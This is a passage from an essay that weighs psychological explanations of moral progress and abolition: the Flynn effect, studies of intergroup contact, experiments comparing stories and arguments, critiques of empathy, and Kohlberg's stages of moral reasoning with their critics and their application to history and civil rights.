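To explain the twentieth century, Pinker turns to the Flynn effect, the long rise in intelligence test scores named after the researcher James Flynn. Scores in many countries rose by roughly three points a decade. Publishers hide the rise by repeatedly resetting the average to 100, but an average person today would score about 130 by the standards of 1910. Scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning, such as completing a pattern of shapes, and much less on vocabulary or arithmetic. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you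 use dogs to hunt rabbits, rather than the expected answer that both are mammals.

Abstract thinking matters to morality because moral arguments often begin with a supposition. Flynn recalled that when his generation asked their parents how they would feel if they woke up black, the parents called it the dumbest thing they had ever heard and asked who had ever woken up black. A person who won't consider the supposition never reaches the inconsistency that the argument is meant to expose. Pinker therefore suggests there may have been a "moral Flynn effect", in which people who had learned to think abstractly became more willing to look beyond their own position.

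The rise in IQ scores cannot explain abolition. The first practical intelligence test dates from 1905, seventeen years after abolition in Brazil, so there are no scores from the period. If scores had always risen by three points a decade, the average Briton of 1790 would have scored about 37 by the standards of 2000, and hardly anyone at that level could have followed a sermon or organised a national petition. The rise must therefore have been slower in earlier periods or have started later. Pinker mainly uses it to explain the rights movements after the Second World War, and for abolition he has to rely on literacy and cosmopolitan life.

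Even for the later movements, the link between abstract thinking and the extension of rights is weak. Rehren and Blunden argue that intelligence may have little to do with how often people reason about morality or how far such reasoning changes their beliefs. Clever people can also make better excuses for injustice. John C. Calhoun, a Yale graduate who was highly skilled at abstract argument, told the US Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good".

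### Does meeting people change minds?

The idea that a cosmopolitan life softens prejudice can at least be tested in the present. In one early study, researchers interviewed white housewives in public housing around 1950. Two projects in Newark put black and white tenants in separate buildings, while two in New York assigned flats without regard to race. The white women in New York thought better of their black neighbours than those in Newark did, and were more in favour of mixed housing. Since officials had allocated the flats, the difference was less likely to come from tolerant women choosing to live there.

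Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, pooled 515 studies of intergroup contact and prejudice, with 250,089 participants in 38 countries. People with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, but the average correlation was only about −0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Contact was associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice.

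The correlation could arise even if contact changed no one, because tolerant people seek out members of other groups and prejudiced people avoid them. Pettigrew and Tropp accept that this happens, but doubt that it explains the whole pattern. If it did, the correlation should be weaker where people had no choice about the contact, but it was somewhat stronger, at −0.28, and in the experiments it was −0.34. They also report a statistical test which suggested that many small studies with weak results were missing from their data. After correction for these, the overall effect was not significant, though a smaller effect remained among the 118 samples with the best controls.

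Later work has been less encouraging. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* reviews the 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice by a respectable 0.39 standard deviations on average, but by only 0.25 where the prejudice concerned race, ethnicity, religion or immigration. In the three studies that published their analysis plans beforehand, the average was 0.016, practically nothing. One of these put Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria into computer classes together for sixteen weeks and found no change in prejudice. No experiment on racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25.

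Surveys that follow the same people over time have another form of the reverse-causation problem. Strongly authoritarian people tend to avoid and dislike outsiders in every wave of a survey, which can look like an effect of contact in a simple model. In *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact*, Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 31 datasets covering 33,348 people. The usual model showed contact improving attitudes, but two models that controlled better for lasting differences between people showed no such effect. The researchers note that the few experiments mostly do favour contact, so it probably helps sometimes, but by less than psychologists believed in 2006.

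Where contact reduces prejudice, it seems to do so more by changing feelings than by providing information. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, compared three ways this might happen. Knowing more about the other group had only a weak relation to prejudice (−0.14). Anxiety about dealing with its members had a much stronger one (0.37), as did empathy (−0.41), though becoming less anxious around people isn't itself a form of empathy. These results fit poorly with Kumar and Campbell's theory, in which better information comes first. However, the empathy figure comes from only 14 samples, and it combines sharing people's feelings with imagining their point of view.

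The research applies poorly to slavery in any case. Few of the Britons who signed petitions against the slave trade could have known an enslaved African, so reading would have had to take the place of contact. Slaveholders had contact with enslaved people every day, but the psychologist Gordon Allport, who gave the contact theory its classic form in 1954, would not have expected this to make them more sympathetic. He thought contact worked best when people had equal status and cooperated towards common goals with the support of the authorities, and plantations met none of these conditions.

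### Stories against arguments

Some experiments compare feeling and argument directly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is known for finding that ethics professors behave no better than other people. In *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022), he recounts that his student Christopher McVey wanted to know whether anything in philosophy does change behaviour.

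Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, ran four experiments online. Participants read an argument for giving to charity, a story about a child helped by donations, both, or a neutral text such as a passage from a school physics book. In the first experiment they said how much of an imaginary $10 they would donate. In the others they had a 10 per cent chance of winning a real $10 and could pledge part of it to charity. Every version with the story raised donations, by about a dollar on average, and so did some of the versions with only an argument. The texts seemed to raise donations more when readers became more absorbed in them.

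Schwitzgebel writes in Nautilus that he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wondered whether the researchers had just written dull arguments, and invited other people to write better ones. The resulting paper, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, draws on 90 submissions. The researchers chose five especially promising arguments and had 2,161 people read either one of these or a neutral text. The arguments raised donations by about a dollar, much as the story had. A good argument can evidently work about as well as a good story, though an average argument might do worse.

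Donors who respond to an argument may not be following its reasoning. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, showed some people figures that made a charity look highly effective and others figures that made it look barely worthwhile, yet both groups gave about the same amount. The figures may have made the appeal seem serious, but people reasoning from them should have given more when the charity looked more effective.

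All these studies measure a small gift made within minutes of reading. Giving up sugar for years or accepting a former slave as an equal is a much larger and more lasting change. Experiments on door-to-door persuasion come closer to measuring the kind of change that matters for rights.

### Whose suffering gets noticed

Paul Bloom and Jesse Prinz object that empathy, by which they mainly mean sharing another person's feelings, is a poor guide to who deserves help. Bloom compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark, and people tend to point it at those who are near, attractive or like themselves. Prinz adds that people can condemn an injustice without sharing the victim's feelings, and that anger is often a stronger motive for action.

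Bloom's favourite evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues published in 1995. Participants read about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who were worse off or had waited longer. About a third did so when told to stay objective, and nearly three-quarters when told to imagine how she felt. Imagining her point of view produced the same favouritism that Bloom attributes to shared feeling, so his objection also applies to Hunt's version of empathy.

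Defenders of feeling have long known about this weakness. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith observed that a European would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. Smith thought something other than sympathy must restrain him, and called it reason, conscience and the "impartial spectator", an imagined onlooker who takes no side.

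The Chinese philosopher Mengzi gave a gentler version of the same reply in the fourth century BCE. A king sees a terrified ox on its way to sacrifice, cannot bear it, and orders his men to use a sheep instead. Mengzi tells him that he spared the ox because he had seen it but not the sheep. He asks why a man who can feel for an ox does nothing for his own people, and urges the king to extend his pity to them rather than distrust it. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, contrasts this with the golden rule. One starts from the concern one already has for people close by and extends it to others, instead of imagining oneself in a stranger's place. Stowe asked the mothers who read her to extend their concern in a similar way.

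The reply is good, but it concedes a lot. If people need reflection to see that the sheep matters as much as the ox, then reflection widens their concern, while feeling provides the material and the motivation. Pinker can accept that, but it is harder to accept for anyone who wants empathy alone to explain abolition. Reflection also has to start from something, and the king would not have thought about the sheep if Mengzi had not mentioned it.

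People with plenty of sympathy may therefore feel it for the wrong side. When Edmund Burke lamented the fate of the French queen in 1790 and said little about the prisoners of the old regime, Thomas Paine replied that Burke "pities the plumage, but forgets the dying bird". Americans faced a similar choice in the 1790s, after slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their masters and thousands of colonists fled to ports such as Baltimore and Philadelphia. Congress voted money for the refugees in 1794. Many had lost everything, but they were also white and nearby, and a good number had been slaveholders.

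## Kohlberg's stages: how moral judgment develops in a person

Singer and Hunt mostly discuss adults who already have moral views and come to apply them to more people. Lawrence Kohlberg studied how people acquire such views while growing up. He and his colleagues interviewed a group of American boys about right and wrong, then reinterviewed them every few years for more than two decades. He concluded that moral reasoning develops everywhere through the same stages in the same order, and that the few people who reach the last stage respect every human being equally. If Kohlberg was right, ordinary moral development leads to wide moral concern unless something stops it.

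### Children as moral philosophers

Kohlberg built on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who published *The Moral Judgment of the Child* in 1932. Piaget told children about a boy who broke fifteen cups while trying to help his mother, and another who broke one cup while trying to steal cookies. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reports that children under about ten thought the boy who broke fifteen cups had done worse, because he had caused more damage, while older children judged by intentions. The younger children also believed that rules came from adults or God and that nobody could change them, but the older ones thought people could if everyone agreed.

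Piaget and Kohlberg held that children work out their moral beliefs through dealing with other people, rather than being born with them or copying them from their parents. Kohlberg (1971), in *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, offers his own son as an example. At four the boy refused to eat meat because it is bad to kill animals, and for six months his parents could not argue him out of it. One night Kohlberg read him a description of a seal hunt, and the boy grew angry and said the only meat he would eat was the hunters. He had not learned this at home. Kohlberg thought his son had combined a natural dislike of killing with an equally natural belief in paying people back, and reached a conclusion no adult would accept.

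### The Heinz dilemma

Kohlberg's best-known question is whether a man called Heinz should have stolen a drug that might save his wife, who is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town discovered the drug. He pays $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can borrow only about $1,000, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug.

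In a national survey, 75 per cent of American adults said that stealing the drug was wrong, though most said they might do it. Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in their verdicts. A young child typically says that Heinz was wrong because he will get punished. Another might say he was right, because he asked first and didn't take anything big, so he won't get punished. Kohlberg placed both children at stage 1, because both judge the theft by whether Heinz will be punished.

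People at different stages can also reach the same verdict. Two Virginians in 1850 might have agreed that it was wrong to help a runaway slave, one because he feared the fine and the other because he thought society would collapse if people chose which laws to obey. Kohlberg would have placed the second man at a higher stage, although his view would have helped the runaway no more than the first man's.

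### Six stages

Kohlberg first interviewed 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16, from middle-class and lower-class families in Chicago. He sorted their moral reasoning into six stages, and later illustrated the stages with the reasons people give for valuing a human life.

| Stage | What makes an act right | Why a human life matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | Obeying the powerful and escaping punishment | The person's property or status |
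| 2. Exchange | Serving one's own needs and trading favours | Its usefulness to that person or to others |
| 3. Good relationships | Meaning well and winning the approval of others | The affection of family and friends |
| 4. Law and order | Doing one's duty and maintaining society | Its place in a moral or religious order |
| 5. Social contract | Respecting individual rights and rules that society has examined and agreed on | A universal human right, and the welfare of the community |
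| 6. Universal principles | Following principles of justice that hold for everyone | The equal worth of every individual |

Stages 1 and 2 make up the preconventional level, at which children see rules as demands other people make on them. Crain reports that one boy at stage 2 thought the answer depended on what Heinz wanted. Heinz could take the drug if he wanted to keep his wife, but he did not have to if he preferred a younger, prettier one.

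At the conventional level, stages 3 and 4, people identify with their family or country and want to live up to its expectations. Don, aged 13, gave a stage 3 answer when he said that Heinz loved his wife, the druggist was unfair, and anyone would have done the same. At stage 4, people often sympathise with Heinz but ask what would happen if everyone broke the law whenever they felt they had a good reason. Kohlberg thought most American adults reasoned at one of these two stages.

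At the postconventional level, people judge the laws and customs of their own society by principles that do not depend on its authority. A young man at stage 5 said that life matters more than property, that Heinz should save even a stranger, and that the judge should punish him lightly to preserve the law. For stage 6, Kohlberg borrowed a test from the philosopher John Rawls. The druggist, Heinz and his wife each imagine not knowing which of the three they will be. Even the druggist would then put life before property, because he might be the wife.

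### Does the circle widen at each stage?

Kohlberg followed two boys to show how a person's idea of the value of life changes. At ten, Tommy was asked whether it is better to save one important person or many unimportant ones. He chose the many, because one man may own a lot of furniture but a whole crowd owns "an awful lot of furniture". At thirteen, he considered whether a doctor should kill a dying woman who is in pain and asks to die. He thought mainly of her husband, who he said could get a new wife, although "it's not really the same". At sixteen, he said that a family has a bond with a human being that it cannot have with a dog.

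Richard had got further by the same age. At sixteen he thought mercy killing destroyed something sacred, because "there's something of God in everyone". At twenty he spoke of rights that come with being human, and at twenty-four he said that a human life has inherent value whether or not any particular person values it. Taken in order, the boys' answers resemble Lecky's expanding circle, with concern passing from possessions to the family and then to all humanity.

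The resemblance is weaker at the higher stages. Richard already believed at sixteen that every human life was sacred. Kohlberg placed him at stage 4 because this belief rested on God's authority, so he presumably would have killed if God had told him to, as God told Abraham. After that, his moral circle stayed the same size and only his reasons changed. His remark about God closely resembles a Quaker saying, and Quakers were among the first to organise against slavery, so a person could evidently condemn slavery without reasoning at stage 5.

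Kohlberg's son had the opposite combination. At four he cared about animals, so his concern extended further than most adults', but Kohlberg expected the most primitive reasoning at that age. How far someone's concern extends is partly separate from how well he can justify it, and abolition depended more on the first.

### What moves a person on

Kohlberg thought that people advance through the stages by thinking about moral problems, and that other people prompt this thinking. He did not think that the stages unfold on a genetic timetable or that parents and teachers instil them.

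Part of moral development is role-taking, or seeing a situation as someone else sees it. A child at stage 1 hardly notices that viewpoints differ. At stage 2 he knows others have their own interests and makes deals with them. At stage 3 he imagines their feelings, and at stage 4 he considers how laws coordinate people who may never meet. Empathy, in Hunt's sense of imagining another person's inner life, is therefore important in Kohlberg's theory, though he treats it as one part of better reasoning.

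People also advance when they meet a problem they cannot solve with the reasoning of their present stage. Crain imagines a man who says everyone should obey the law because society depends on it. A woman replies that Nazi Germany was well organised. To answer her, he has to ask what makes a society good as well as orderly, which is a stage 5 question.

Finally, hearing reasoning slightly better than one's own helps a person advance. Kohlberg and his colleagues found that children understand the stages below their own, often the next one up, and occasionally the one after that. If they understand the next stage, they tend to prefer it. When a child at stage 3 argues with one at stage 4, the stage 3 child tends to move up, while the stage 4 child understands the other's argument but doesn't accept it. This would give moral development a direction, much like Singer's escalator. It also suggests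 why a sound argument may have no effect, since a speech about universal rights could be too advanced for an audience that thinks mainly about family and reputation.

Moshe Blatt, one of Kohlberg's students, tested these ideas in a class of sixth-graders, who are about eleven or twelve. He told them about a Mr Jones, whose son was badly hurt. Jones had no car, a stranger refused to lend him one, and Jones took it by force. One boy felt that the stranger had behaved wrongly, but a classmate pointed out that he had broken no law. The boy now needed a way to say that something can be wrong without being illegal. (Blatt then supplied the distinction himself, which Crain thinks may have robbed the boy of the chance to find it.)

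After twelve weekly discussions, more than half the class had moved up a full stage. Kohlberg reports a smaller effect in junior high and high school groups, where 35 per cent of students moved up a stage in four months, compared with 5 per cent of those who had no such lessons. Later attempts by other researchers usually produced a gain of a third of a stage or less. Discussion seems to help students advance, but slowly, even when a teacher chooses the problems.

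### Do people go through the stages in order?

Kohlberg's early evidence came largely from comparing children of different ages. These comparisons could show that older children reason differently from younger ones, but not that each child passes through every stage. When researchers retested the same teenagers every three years, most stayed at the same stage or moved up one. But some seemed to skip a stage and others moved backwards, neither of which should happen under the theory.

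Kohlberg responded by rewriting the scoring manual and, to some extent, the definitions of the stages. He and his colleagues developed the new manual using interviews with seven boys from the original sample, then tested it on 51 others, whom they had interviewed at least three times over twenty years. Using a separate group for the test reduces the suspicion that would normally arise when researchers change a measure after an unwelcome result. Anne Colby and her colleagues published the results in 1983. Nobody skipped a stage, and only about 6 per cent showed signs of moving backwards. According to Crain, four other long-term studies had similar results, with at most 15 per cent regressing. This is good evidence for the order of the stages, at least when people answer questions like the one about Heinz.

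Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a graph of Colby's data, shows stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 rises and then falls, while stage 4 grows steadily. The stricter scoring manual had made the higher stages harder to reach. Under the old scoring, stage 4 was dominant by age sixteen, but under the new scoring it became dominant only when the boys were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 first appeared in their mid-twenties and never became common.

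Kohlberg dropped stage 6 from the scoring manual because researchers had not been finding people who consistently reasoned that way, and he decided that his dilemmas could not separate it from stage 5. He kept it as a "theoretical stage" and scored all postconventional answers as stage 5, including any like the one Richard gave at twenty-four. So the best-known part of the theory, a final stage of equal respect for everyone, has the least evidence.

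Researchers have also tested whether people recognise the order of the stages. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, had 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students sort typical statements from each stage by how sophisticated they seemed. Both groups put them in roughly the order Kohlberg predicted. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, found no clear ordering among 234 people who took the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rate ready-made reasons instead of giving their own. The interviews remain the stronger evidence, because people had to produce their own reasoning, repeatedly over many years.

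The evidence supports Kohlberg's account of the lowest stages less well than his account of the middle ones. He described young children as caring about punishment and power. But Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, report that children of three and four typically say hitting would be wrong even where no rule forbids it and adults have allowed it, and explain this by the harm it does. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, showed children of this age and undergraduates a video of someone either destroying another person's artwork or playing a game wrongly. At every age, viewers' pupils responded differently to the two acts, and viewers paid more attention to the victim of the moral offence.

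If three-year-olds already object to harm in itself, people don't need to pass through several stages to see that whipping a person is bad. It is harder to explain why adults who know this make an exception for some victims. Dahl and Srinivasan mention new knowledge as one source of later change, because it lets people apply existing concerns to new cases. This is close to Kumar and Campbell's account of how better information leads people to revise their moral judgments.

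### Other cultures and the top of the scale

Anthropologists warned Kohlberg that he would have to start from scratch in every new culture. He tried his story anyway in a Taiwanese village and in a village of the Atayal, an indigenous people of Taiwan, changing it so that the wife was starving and the husband could steal food for her. Many Taiwanese boys said he should, because if she died he would have to pay for an expensive funeral. Funerals mattered less to the Atayal, and the boys there said he needed his wife to cook for him. Kohlberg was relieved, because both groups were calculating what the wife was worth to her husband, which is stage 2 reasoning with different local details.

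Kohlberg found that middle-class city boys in the United States, Taiwan and Mexico moved through the stages in the same order, though a little more slowly outside the United States. In two isolated villages, one in Turkey and one in Yucatán, conventional reasoning increased between the ages of ten and sixteen but had not clearly overtaken preconventional reasoning by sixteen. In the three cultures he compared, middle-class children moved through the stages faster and further than lower-class children.

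Two larger reviews partly support Kohlberg. According to Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin's *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021), John Snarey reviewed 45 studies in 27 countries in 1985 and found preconventional and conventional reasoning in every culture. He also found good support for a fixed order of stages where researchers had adapted the stories and interviewed people in their own language. John Gibbs and his colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries in 2007 and, according to *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct*, concluded that the first four stages may be universal.

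Neither result extends to the postconventional stages. In isolated villages and tribal communities, researchers rarely found an adult beyond stage 3. Kohlberg thought this was because care and empathy work well where everybody knows everybody, so villagers seldom meet a problem that would push them to a higher stage. People who move to a city have to deal with strangers and begin to see the need for impersonal laws. This explanation is plausible and fits Pinker's emphasis on cosmopolitan life. But villagers may also develop in directions that Kohlberg's scale doesn't measure.

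The anthropologist Richard Shweder allowed for such directions by distinguishing three kinds of ethics. The ethics of autonomy protects individuals and their rights, that of community protects the group and its members' duties, and that of divinity protects the soul. Bentahila and colleagues argue that Kohlberg reduced morality to autonomy, which is especially prominent in Western countries. Kohlberg's own wording partly supports this, since he called stage 5 the "official" morality of the American government and Constitution.

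According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* entry, Western philosophers were also annoyed that Kohlberg seemed to give scientific backing to Immanuel Kant's ethics, which rests on respect for persons, over rivals such as utilitarianism. Kohlberg saw "utilitarian overtones" in stage 5, so Singer, a utilitarian who gives equal weight to the interests of animals, would probably have scored below Kant. Interviews with Chicago schoolboys seem unlikely to settle a dispute between two schools of moral philosophy.

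Kohlberg could reply that a view with a local origin can still be correct, as a scientific theory can. That would defend stage 6 as an ideal, but not his psychological claim that people everywhere develop towards it. The evidence supports a common path through the conventional stages but gives little indication of where, if anywhere, it leads after that.

### Care and justice

The psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in 1982 that he had derived his stages entirely from interviews with males. She argued that women more often think about morality in terms of relationships and care for particular people, which counts as stage 3 in Kohlberg's manual, while men more often talk about rules and rights, which can earn them stage 4 or 5. Women would then seem less mature merely because they had different concerns. Gilligan interviewed women deciding whether to have an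 abortion, and argued that an ethics of care develops in its own way, as women move beyond conventional ideas of what they owe to others.

Later data gave little support to a large difference between the sexes. Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, pooled the available research and found that women used care reasoning slightly more, by 0.28 standard deviations, and men used justice reasoning slightly more, by 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.28 means that the average woman uses care reasoning more than about 61 per cent of men do, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

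These findings don't answer Gilligan's objection to the ranking itself, which does not depend on who uses which kind of reasoning. Stowe appealed to family affection when she asked mothers to imagine a trader coming for their child. A reader who condemned slavery on those grounds would probably have scored at stage 3, while one who said that it violated the social contract would have scored at stage 5. Kohlberg thought the second answer more adequate, chiefly because it also protects people whom nobody loves. But that doesn't mean the second reader better understood what was wrong with selling the child, or was more likely to do something about it.

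### From judgment to action

Kohlberg believed that people who truly understand justice tend to act on it, and in 1971 he cited figures to support this. In one study of a hundred sixth-graders, 75 per cent of those at the first four stages cheated on a test when they had the chance, compared with 20 per cent of those at stages 5 and 6. Among college students, the figures were 42 and 11 per cent. He also cited Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which a researcher ordered people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Of those at stage 6, 75 per cent refused or stopped, compared with 13 per cent of those at lower stages.

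These numbers depend on the old scoring. Under the 1983 manual, stage 5 does not appear before the mid-twenties, so a sixth-grader could hardly reach it, and nobody scores at stage 6. The children who cheated less may well have reasoned better than their classmates, but they were not postconventional by the 1983 scoring.

In 1980, Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies of moral reasoning and behaviour and concluded that the two are related overall, but that other factors must help to explain the connection. One such factor may be how strongly a person needs his conduct to match his judgments, which is also the motive Singer relies on. Kohlberg himself later accepted, in a 1984 model with Daniel Candee, that besides judging correctly, people must feel personally responsible for acting and have the strength of will to do it.

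Dennis Krebs spent years testing Kohlberg's theory outside the interview room and came to think that it applied mainly to interviews. Krebs (2005), in *An Evolutionary Reconceptualization of Kohlberg's Model of Moral Development*, reports that people reason at lower stages about business deals, family quarrels and drunk driving than about the Heinz dilemma. Young adults gave lower-stage answers while drinking at bars and parties than in a university setting, and students gave lower-stage answers when addressing a business professor than when addressing a philosophy professor. Krebs concluded that people keep their old ways of reasoning after acquiring new ones and use whichever suits the occasion. Sometimes they act first and look for a justification afterwards, as Haidt would expect.

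For slavery, the personal sacrifice involved in acting matters most. Krebs cites the psychologist Kevin MacDonald, who concluded in 1988 that moral reasoning has only a weak link to behaviour unless acting on it requires little sacrifice. Signing a petition in Manchester required almost none, but a planter who freed his slaves gave up much of his wealth. MacDonald added that people who reason at the higher stages are better at finding reasons that make self-interest look respectable. An educated planter might therefore have scored very well in Kohlberg's interview and still kept his slaves.

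## From persons to societies: stages applied to history and civil rights

Kohlberg followed individuals from boyhood into their thirties. Abolition took several generations, so his theory can explain it only if something connects individual development with the history of societies. He found one connection in the work of an Edwardian sociologist.

### Hobhouse's four stages

L. T. Hobhouse, in *Morals in Evolution* (1906), compared the laws, customs and religions of societies across the world and arranged their moral ideas in four stages:

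1. People follow customs that protect them only indirectly. The blood feud makes killing dangerous, but a man joins it to avenge his kin, and he may have no general objection to killing.
2. People recognise direct duties, such as respecting life and property, but owe them only to their own group.
3. Religions and philosophers set up ideals for all humanity, and rights that once depended on membership of a group begin to belong to everyone.
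4. People stop resting these ideals on the supernatural and judge them by what they contribute to human development.

The step from the second stage to the third amounts to inclusive progress. Hobhouse did not try to explain this step; he wanted to establish the order of the stages and largely left their causes to others. He compared his work to describing the physical forms of animals and plants, and said his results would remain standing "if the theory of evolution were shattered".

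Hobhouse also distinguished between better moral ideas, better institutions and better people, and he was most confident that the ideas had improved. Any student can learn what Newton discovered, but each person has to develop a good character afresh. Hobhouse thought the evidence could not settle whether people's inborn character had improved, and he even suspected that religious persecution and celibacy had kept many of the best men and women from having children. He thought moral progress was mainly progress in ideas, which tradition passes on. A Victorian who condemned slavery might therefore have inherited a better idea from his parents without reasoning any better than his ancestors.

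Hobhouse did not think progress was automatic either. In an edition printed during the First World War, he conceded that humanitarian ethics was in eclipse and that the world might have to go through another period of barbarism.

Kohlberg took less from Hobhouse than the shared word "stages" suggests. *Societal Complexity and Moral Development* (Edwards, 1975) traces Kohlberg's three levels to the philosophers John Dewey and James Tufts, and his emphasis on role-taking to George Herbert Mead. Hobhouse supplied the link between social evolution and moral progress. Kohlberg called his own version "a mild doctrine of social evolutionism". He thought that people were likely to develop further in societies with more complex institutions, and used this to explain why interviewers found so little higher-stage reasoning in isolated villages. He left the history of whole cultures to Hobhouse. A 1960s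 encyclopedia article called *Moral Development*, evidently by Kohlberg, refers readers to Hobhouse's *Morals in Evolution* as still the most comprehensive treatment.

The doctrine makes institutions the cause and reasoning the effect, which is awkward for anyone who wants moral stages to explain abolition. Edwards's research in Kenya in 1972–73 supports the doctrine on this point. She interviewed 52 students at the University of Nairobi, and her assistants interviewed 61 secondary students and respected adults in seven communities. People who reasoned at stage 4 tended to think of themselves as members of a modern nation, while those who reasoned at stage 3 tended to think mainly of their local community. Edwards proposed that each kind of reasoning suits the disputes that the people who use it have to settle. If she is right, building a national state changes how its citizens reason, and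 a rise in their stage may follow political change instead of producing it.

### Kohlberg's America

Kohlberg nevertheless held that the American Constitution expresses stage 5 morality, because it rests on individual rights and on procedures for changing the law by agreement. Most American adults, by contrast, reasoned at stages 3 and 4. He thought the country's leaders had usually spoken from higher stages, and his favourite example was Martin Luther King, whom he placed at stage 6. Kohlberg wrote that King, Lincoln, Thoreau and Socrates could understand one another across the centuries because few principles are comprehensive enough to satisfy a thinking person, and most of those amount to justice.

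The Constitution shows that stage 5 reasoning can coexist with slavery. As written in 1787, it counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress and required the return of people who escaped. Nearly a fifth of the population was enslaved at the first census. The framers could reason about rights and consent in an advanced way while leaving these people out of the agreement, because stage 5 describes how people justify a political order and does not specify whom they must consult.

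Noon (2023), in *Moral psychology and civil rights protesters*, points out that the boys in Kohlberg's original sample were all white and that the dilemmas he gave them mentioned neither slavery nor racial discrimination. The civil rights movement changed Kohlberg's interests. He gave a memorial lecture after King's assassination in 1968, and he began asking people about Americans who broke the law before the Civil War to help slaves escape. He expected people to reason about this much as they did about the Heinz dilemma, since in both cases a law conflicts with a person's life or freedom.

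The dilemma is a sensible test of reasoning, but we can learn little about history from it. Someone interviewed in 1970 already knew that slavery was wrong and that the people who hid fugitives had won the argument. A farmer in Ohio who found a fugitive in his barn in 1850 did not know this, and he risked a heavy fine for helping. Krebs also found that people reason at lower stages about real problems than about the Heinz dilemma, which is another reason to doubt Kohlberg's expectation.

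In 1976, Kohlberg published an essay on the quest for justice in two centuries of American history and in the schools of his day. According to Noon, Kohlberg argued in it that only a right to human dignity could adequately justify the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Even if he was right, the judges may have ruled as they did for other reasons. To show that stage 6 reasoning caused the decision, a historian would need evidence of what persuaded them.

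### A rising average or a principled few

Moral stages could affect history in two ways. The average person's moral reasoning might advance until most people found slavery or segregation indefensible, which would make reasoning a direct cause of the change. Or the average might stay where it was while a few people at the highest stages persuaded or pressured the rest to follow them, which would make reasoning mostly an indirect cause.

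To show that a rising average explains a reform, researchers would need to compare similar groups of adults at different dates. They would have to find that reasoning advanced before the reform, and that the people who advanced were the ones who changed their minds. No such evidence exists for abolition, since Kohlberg began interviewing in the 1950s. Edwards noted in 1975 that even for the modern United States, nobody had estimated how many adults were at each of the upper four stages. Researchers could try scoring old letters and speeches, but the writers would be unusually educated and would have suited their arguments to their audiences.

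A higher average stage would not necessarily have helped the enslaved, either. People who move from stage 3 to stage 4 come to care more about upholding the law, which might have made them more willing to return fugitives where the law protected slavery. Stage 5 gives people better grounds for resisting a law, but it was uncommon even among Kohlberg's subjects in their thirties. If Georgian Britons were no more advanced, nearly all who signed antislavery petitions reasoned at the conventional stages, 3 and 4.

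In *An evolutionary perspective on Kohlberg's theory of moral development*, Mathes (2019) tries to show that moral reasoning and social organisation advanced together. Mathes matches stage 3 to hunter-gatherer bands, stage 4 to nation states, and stages 5 and 6 to international organisations. Participants completed scales measuring their use of each kind of reasoning. They also stated how much of their resources they intended to invest over their lifetimes in themselves, their relatives, their friends, American strangers and foreign strangers.

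Favouring stage 1 and 2 reasons was associated with investing in oneself, and favouring stage 3 reasons with investing in family and friends. The association extended to American strangers at stage 4 and to foreigners at stage 6. This is some evidence that people who favour higher-stage reasons also claim wider concern, though the pattern breaks at stage 5, which was not associated with investing in siblings, friends or foreigners.

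The results cannot show that one kind of reasoning came before another in history, because all the participants were alive at the same time. A simpler explanation of the results is that people who like to think of themselves as principled both endorse lofty reasons and promise to be generous.

To show that a principled few led these changes, we would need evidence that the leaders reasoned at higher stages than comparable people who stayed at home or joined the other side, and that their followers responded to that reasoning. Kohlberg's finding that people tend to prefer reasoning one stage above their own might explain why a stage 4 listener followed a stage 5 speaker. But stage 6 reasoning would be too far above most of the public for this explanation to apply.

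Kohlberg also tried to explain why people hated King. He thought King had "the arrogance not only to teach justice but to live it", which made others uneasy about their own goodness. Perhaps some people admired better reasoning while others resented it. But Kohlberg's theory does not predict who will have which reaction, which it needs to do because it accounts equally well for both.

A further difficulty with using King as evidence is that, according to Noon, Kohlberg came to define stage 6 partly by its ability to justify civil disobedience, which he thought stage 5 could not do. King's defence of breaking unjust laws then counts as stage 6 more or less by definition, so it is not independent evidence that great reformers reason at stage 6.

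### Who sat in at Berkeley

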